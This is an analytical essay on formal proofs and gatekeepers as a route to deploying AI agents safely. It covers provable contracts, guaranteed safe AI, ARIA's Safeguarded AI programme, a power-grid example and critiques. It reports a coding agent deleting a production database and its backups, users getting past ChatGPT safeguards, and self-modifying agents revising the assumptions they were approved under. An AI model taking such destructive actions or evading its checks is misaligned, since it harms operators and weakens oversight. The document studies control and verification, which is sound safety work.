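An agent can also cause harm without breaking its specification or exceeding its permissions. Lambert cites a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all the backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The provider accepted the call, so the agent evidently had credentials that allowed it. A stricter policy could have prevented the deletion, since few coding tasks require permission to delete backups.

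Stricter permissions don't help when the harmful action looks the same as the useful one. Slides on agent security from UT Austin give the example of a program that submits students' grades to a university's website. The operating system can control which website the program contacts, but it can't tell a right grade from a wrong one. An agent needs permission to submit grades to do this job, and that permission also lets it record a failing grade for a student who passed.

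An action can be within an agent's permissions and still cause harm. OpenShell's containment query describes an action by its program, host, port, connection type, method and path, but not by the text of the message. If an agent may post comments on a public GitHub issue, it can post a customer's password there, and the solver will correctly report that the action is within the approved policy. Similarly, an insulin agent allowed to give up to 10 units could give 10 to a patient who needs 4, and a proof that it never exceeds the maximum would still be valid.

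For cases like the grades, the slides recommend adding another control in the application itself. The agent states its intended action, and a person approves that specific action. The software checks again before releasing it, then records what happened so that the agent's account isn't the only evidence. A developer could prove that the software never submits a grade without approval, and the proof would hold however the agent changed. Whether the grade is right would still depend on the person approving it, who may have several hundred to review.

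## The proposal to make proof the condition of deployment

Some researchers want governments to require a formal guarantee of safety before a powerful AI may act where failure could do serious harm. The guarantee would limit the harm an agent does in the world, as well as the actions it can request, which are all that a proof about permissions covers. A British government agency set out to show that this is practical in industries such as electricity supply. It has since moved the work to cybersecurity, so nobody yet knows whether a proof would have persuaded those industries.

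### The argument for requiring proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the point that no AI, however capable, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust design a system and prove it safe, then use a small checker to verify the proof, as with proof-carrying code.

In "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose building the proof check into hardware. Their "provable contract" is a secure device that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. A DNA synthesiser would refuse to make a sequence without a proof of safety, and an AI chip would refuse to run a program without one. A "provable meta-contract" would control changes to other contracts, for example by setting the vote needed to amend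 one. If a self-modifying agent ran on such a chip, a new version of the agent would not start without a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro would use AI to discover a useful algorithm and then convert it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They don't expect anyone to verify large neural networks directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which software extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. But most of what people want from a language model lacks an obvious specification like the one for addition.

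They model their policy on drug regulation. A company can't sell a new drug until it has satisfied the FDA that the drug is safe. They would apply the same rule to potentially harmful AI and have hardware enforce it automatically. But drug makers show safety through clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence, and the FDA's change plans for AI devices also rely on statistics. The comparison therefore supports requiring strong evidence before deployment, but it doesn't show that the evidence has to be a proof. In the talk, Tegmark asked for something closer to that standard. He said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, should be illegal without at least "quantitative safety bounds".

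### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals its name and a common structure. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

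The guarantee may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, particularly when people are trying to make the system fail. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory helped bring failures below 0.4 per cent a decade. The bridge example is a good argument for mathematical models but a weaker one for proof, because engineers combine their models with safety margins, tests of materials and inspections rather than proving that a bridge will stand.

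The three parts can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade each on its own scale.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0–5 | No explicit model | 3: experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification, 0–7 | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to state | Everything people might want, in every context |
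| Verifier, 0–10 | No quantitative guarantee | 4: software searches automatically for inputs that cause failures | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Under the proposal, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher. At level 8, the verifier can report how much it has not covered when it stops. At level 9, it gives a guaranteed upper bound on the true probability of failure.

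A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. At level 1, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Even a perfect proof against that model would show only that the agent is safe in the simulator.

The £50,000 daily limit on the payments agent is unusual because it reaches the highest level for a world model without having one. It doesn't need one, since the total stays within the limit whatever happens outside the software.

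Dalrymple and colleagues argue that having to repeat a full set of tests for each new system gives developers an incentive to cut corners. They expect that checking another system would cost much less once a good specification and a method of verification exist. This difference matters for agents that change often. They also suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

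### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. When the programme launched in April 2024, ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, as The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author on the guaranteed safe AI paper.

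The original plan, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described a "gatekeeper" that would keep an AI within agreed limits for one particular job. It would work roughly as follows:

1. AI models help experts write a world model and a safety specification, and people audit both.
2. Developers train a controller for the job in a form that is easier to verify.
3. An AI searches for a proof that the controller's probability of breaking the specification is below a set limit, and a simple trusted program checks the proof.
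4. In operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. A backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over if verification of the main one fails.

The last step is a form of run-time assurance. The new aim was to have AI write the models and proofs, which would make the method usable on systems too complicated for engineers to model by hand.

Dalrymple wanted to apply this in places where operators were reluctant to use AI because it was unreliable. The candidates included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Each application had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year at full scale. A guaranteed AI would only have to improve on existing methods by enough to pay for the modelling and proof. It wouldn't have to outperform an unrestricted AI, because operators in these markets won't use one.

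He also hoped that success would change how countries and companies compete over AI. In a simplified game-theory model, rivals could rationally agree to use very powerful AI only with guarantees, provided that the research made powerful AI safe to release within 15 years and that AI with guarantees delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't estimates of industry demand.

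### What a proof about a power grid would involve

A grid operator must keep electricity supply equal to demand at every moment. In Britain, the current alternates at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). If a power station fails, the frequency drops, and if it drops too far, automatic switches disconnect some customers to protect the rest of the system.

Suppose an agent decides every five minutes which power stations run and how much reserve to keep ready. The world model would have to include the range of demand, the output of wind and solar farms, the capacity of the lines, how fast the reserve responds and which failures can happen together. It would also have to include the energy stored in spinning turbines, which slows the fall in frequency after a failure.

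One line of the specification might require the frequency to stay above 49.5 Hz if any single power station fails. Let L be the output of the largest station in megawatts, and E the energy stored in the turbines in megawatt-seconds. When the station fails, the frequency starts to fall by about 50L/2E Hz each second. If a reserve of at least L megawatts takes over within T seconds, the total fall is at most about 50LT/2E. Keeping that below 0.5 Hz requires

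E ≥ 50 × L × T

If the largest station produces 1,000 megawatts and the reserve responds in 3 seconds, the grid needs at least 150,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its turbines. If the agent finds a cheaper schedule that uses more wind power but leaves only 120,000 megawatt-seconds, the frequency could fall by 0.625 Hz, so the gatekeeper rejects the schedule and the backup supplies a more expensive one. A real specification would have many more lines, including some on voltage and overloaded cables.

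As with the braking rule, the operator can retrain the agent or let it rewrite its own code, as long as the gatekeeper checks every schedule.

An update that widens the agent's powers, however, may require new proofs. If the agent were allowed to trade the electricity in the batteries that provide the reserve, it could sell the reserve shortly before a power station fails, so the assumption that at least L megawatts are available would need its own proof. The grid also changes, even when the agent doesn't. Dalrymple mentioned new rooftop solar panels as a reason to keep network models up to date, and each revision of a model means rechecking the proofs that rely on it.

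Errors in the world model limit the guarantee that a proof can provide. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has 105,120 five-minute steps, so even a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step reduces the guaranteed probability for the whole year to about 90 per cent. Renewing the approval every day lets the operator correct the model sooner, but the daily risks still add up.

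The British power cut of 9 August 2019 shows how a reasonable model can fail. The operator held about 1,000 megawatts of reserve, enough for the largest single loss it had to plan for. After a lightning strike, a gas-fired station and an offshore wind farm both lost output, and many small generators disconnected themselves. The grid lost almost 1,900 megawatts, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and more than a million customers lost power. A gatekeeper whose model allowed for only one large failure would have approved that day's schedule, and its proof would have been correct under that model. The operator could hold enough reserve for several failures at once, but customers would have to pay for it, so somebody has to decide how much to buy.

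### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA began by funding small projects to explore applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical sectors. One team studied the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with industrial partners on products.

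In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

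The agency later dropped its planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications as well, in which software controls physical equipment such as a power grid. Teams from the first round could finish their work. ARIA explained that the programme had assumed AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and that this had turned out to be wrong. Defending software against AI-assisted attacks had become more urgent.

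Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on the gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware. ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an account from within the agency, the teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep raising their targets as AI improves.

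Cybersecurity is a sensible field in which to try proof. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American defence programme in which verified software withstood prolonged attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Machine-written proofs have since made such work much cheaper. But the original plan would have judged success by whether an organisation kept a gatekeeper-protected AI in regular use, which would have tested whether guarantees can open markets that are closed to AI. ARIA cancelled the second round because AI was advancing quickly, so the cancellation isn't evidence that operators would have refused such a system. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications.

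### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical world is too messy to capture in symbols. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. Removing every software fault would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

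Proofs about living things are harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly said that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

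A critical reply to Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is much more realistic, because a machine can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, though it could still make one that nobody had thought to list.

Omohundro answered in the comments on the essay that engineers don't have to verify the world as it is, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. He added that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everyday conditions. This was partly a response to an older worry. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Other commenters replied that knowing the basic laws doesn't provide a usable model of a large system, and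 that engineers depend on measurements at every level. The 2019 power cut supports them, since it was caused by ordinary engineering failures that existing physics could explain.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more practical answer, which is to have the world model give a range of possible behaviours when it can't predict a single one, and to require the specification to hold for all of them. A grid operator doesn't need to know when each household will boil a kettle if the schedule is safe for any demand between, say, 28 and 34 gigawatts. The wider the range, the more reserve the operator has to buy, and for some tasks no action will be safe across the whole range.

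They also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity only if the world were fairly predictable, in which case people could model it too. It doesn't follow that people could model it well enough for a guarantee, which would have to cover every plan that might work, when the AI needs only one.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least written down. This is true, and it helps regulators, who can challenge a written assumption. Some researchers also hope that agents will build these models as they learn. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that software can analyse formally, so that an agent can detect when it is departing from its specification. This would create a new control problem for a self-modifying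 agent, because an agent that can revise the world model can also revise the assumptions on which it was approved.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

A verifier with a perfect model of the world would still need a definition of harm. One commenter on Dickson's essay gave the example of a program that exchanges messages with other computers, where a harmless-looking sequence of messages might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. It is feasible to prove that a program does what its owner wants, but proving that it never damages anything elsewhere requires a description of everything it could damage.

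In his original plan for ARIA, Dalrymple proposed defining harm by comparison with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. A specification could limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would otherwise have been unharmed. This works for a robot that fetches tools, because nobody is hurt if the robot does nothing. On a power grid, however, doing nothing would cause a blackout, so no blackout would count against the agent and even a terrible controller would pass. The specification has to compare the agent with the present operator instead, which requires modelling how people in a control room would have responded.

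A developer can also use something easier to measure as a proxy for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. For example, a grid agent that must minimise the number of customers it disconnects might always cut off one hospital instead of a hundred houses.

They suggest specifying safety for the whole system when its parts are too hard to specify. Nobody can define every image that a car's camera should recognise as a pedestrian, but a developer can require the car to keep a safe distance from people. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. The people affected would still have to choose between them, and Ammann's plan includes research on how groups with different interests could make such choices.

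### Whether a proof gives false confidence

A buyer may hear "proved safe" and stop asking what the proof covered. Dickson adds that even when the model and specification are good, it is hard to know that the proof describes the machine in use. An inspector can't easily confirm that every circuit in a DNA synthesiser matches the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all. He concludes that such guarantees would need continual physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

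Self-modification makes this worse, because a proof about an agent may no longer apply once the agent has changed itself. Proof-carrying code solves the problem for a program on the user's own computer, but the user of a remote system has to trust the company or secure hardware to report which version is running. Ammann treats this as unsolved and writes that a proof's value is limited by the number of parties willing to act on it.

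Dalrymple and colleagues would guard against misplaced confidence by monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. On the grid, a monitor could compare the predicted frequency with the measured one and switch to the backup controller when they differ. This detects errors that develop slowly, but in 2019 the frequency reached its lowest point within minutes, and by then switching controllers could not have replaced the missing power.

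### Where approvals already accept proof

Regulators in a few fields have accepted mathematical proof as evidence for decades, usually in place of particular tests. Civil aviation's main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has up to 71 objectives, many of which companies traditionally meet through reviews and tests. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets companies meet some of those objectives with formal analysis instead. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs on the A380.

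A company that wants credit for a proof under DO-333 has to use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, show that its method is sound, and state and justify its assumptions. It must still test the software on the real hardware. The proof has to start from requirements that engineers have developed and reviewed. A neural network has no such detailed requirements, so the developer of a learning flight controller could use DO-333 for proofs about a monitor or a backup, but not for much about the learned part.

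Railways have gone further. The 2011 edition of the European standard for railway software, EN 50128, highly recommended formal methods for the two most demanding safety levels. The best-known example is Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened with driverless trains in 1998. Patrick Behm and colleagues reported in 1999 that the developers had proved roughly 27,800 statements about the safety-critical software. The developers skipped unit tests for that software, and later testing found no bugs in it. They still tested the complete system, including on the line itself.

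This is probably the closest precedent for using proof to help get an automatic system deployed where failure could kill many people. It also supports Omohundro's point about design. The builders made the surroundings fit the model by running the trains in closed tunnels with doors along the platform edge, so the software doesn't have to predict what a cyclist or a child will do. A grid operator can do some of this by requiring generators to stay connected during a disturbance, but a hospital can't make its patients fit a model.

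Neither precedent involved software that rewrote itself. In both, the authority already had a procedure for approving software, and proof made the evidence better or cheaper. Even an excellent proof may add little where the procedure limits how much reliability can be claimed for software. The British nuclear industry's limit would have applied to proved programs too. Where guidance leaves agents out, as SR 26-2 does for American banks, a developer with a proof has no agreed standard to meet.

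An organisation that refuses an agent on its own judgement is easier to persuade. A grid operator already calculates how much reserve it needs, so a gatekeeper that enforces the same calculation would address a concern its engineers deal with every day. The engineers would probably still want to run the agent alongside the existing control room for a year, without giving it control, because a trial can reveal mistakes in the model that no proof would find.

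### Liability and public acceptance

An operator may accept the proof and still refuse to deploy the agent because it would have to pay if something went wrong. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without showing that the maker was careless. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. A maker that controls the updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

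A proof isn't a defence in itself under these rules. It could help a maker show that its software didn't cause a particular accident, but it also lists its assumptions in writing, and an injured person's lawyer will look for one that the maker had reason to doubt. Insurers would want to know how often the assumptions fail, which takes operating experience. A contract by the developer to cover losses might persuade an operator more than a stronger theorem would.

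The public may also judge a system by standards other than those in its specification. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, and a proof that the taxi always did so after a collision would have been correct even in this case.

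California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. The state's motor vehicle department said the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service the following year. A better specification might have prevented the dragging, but no proof about the car could have resolved the department's complaint about misrepresentation.
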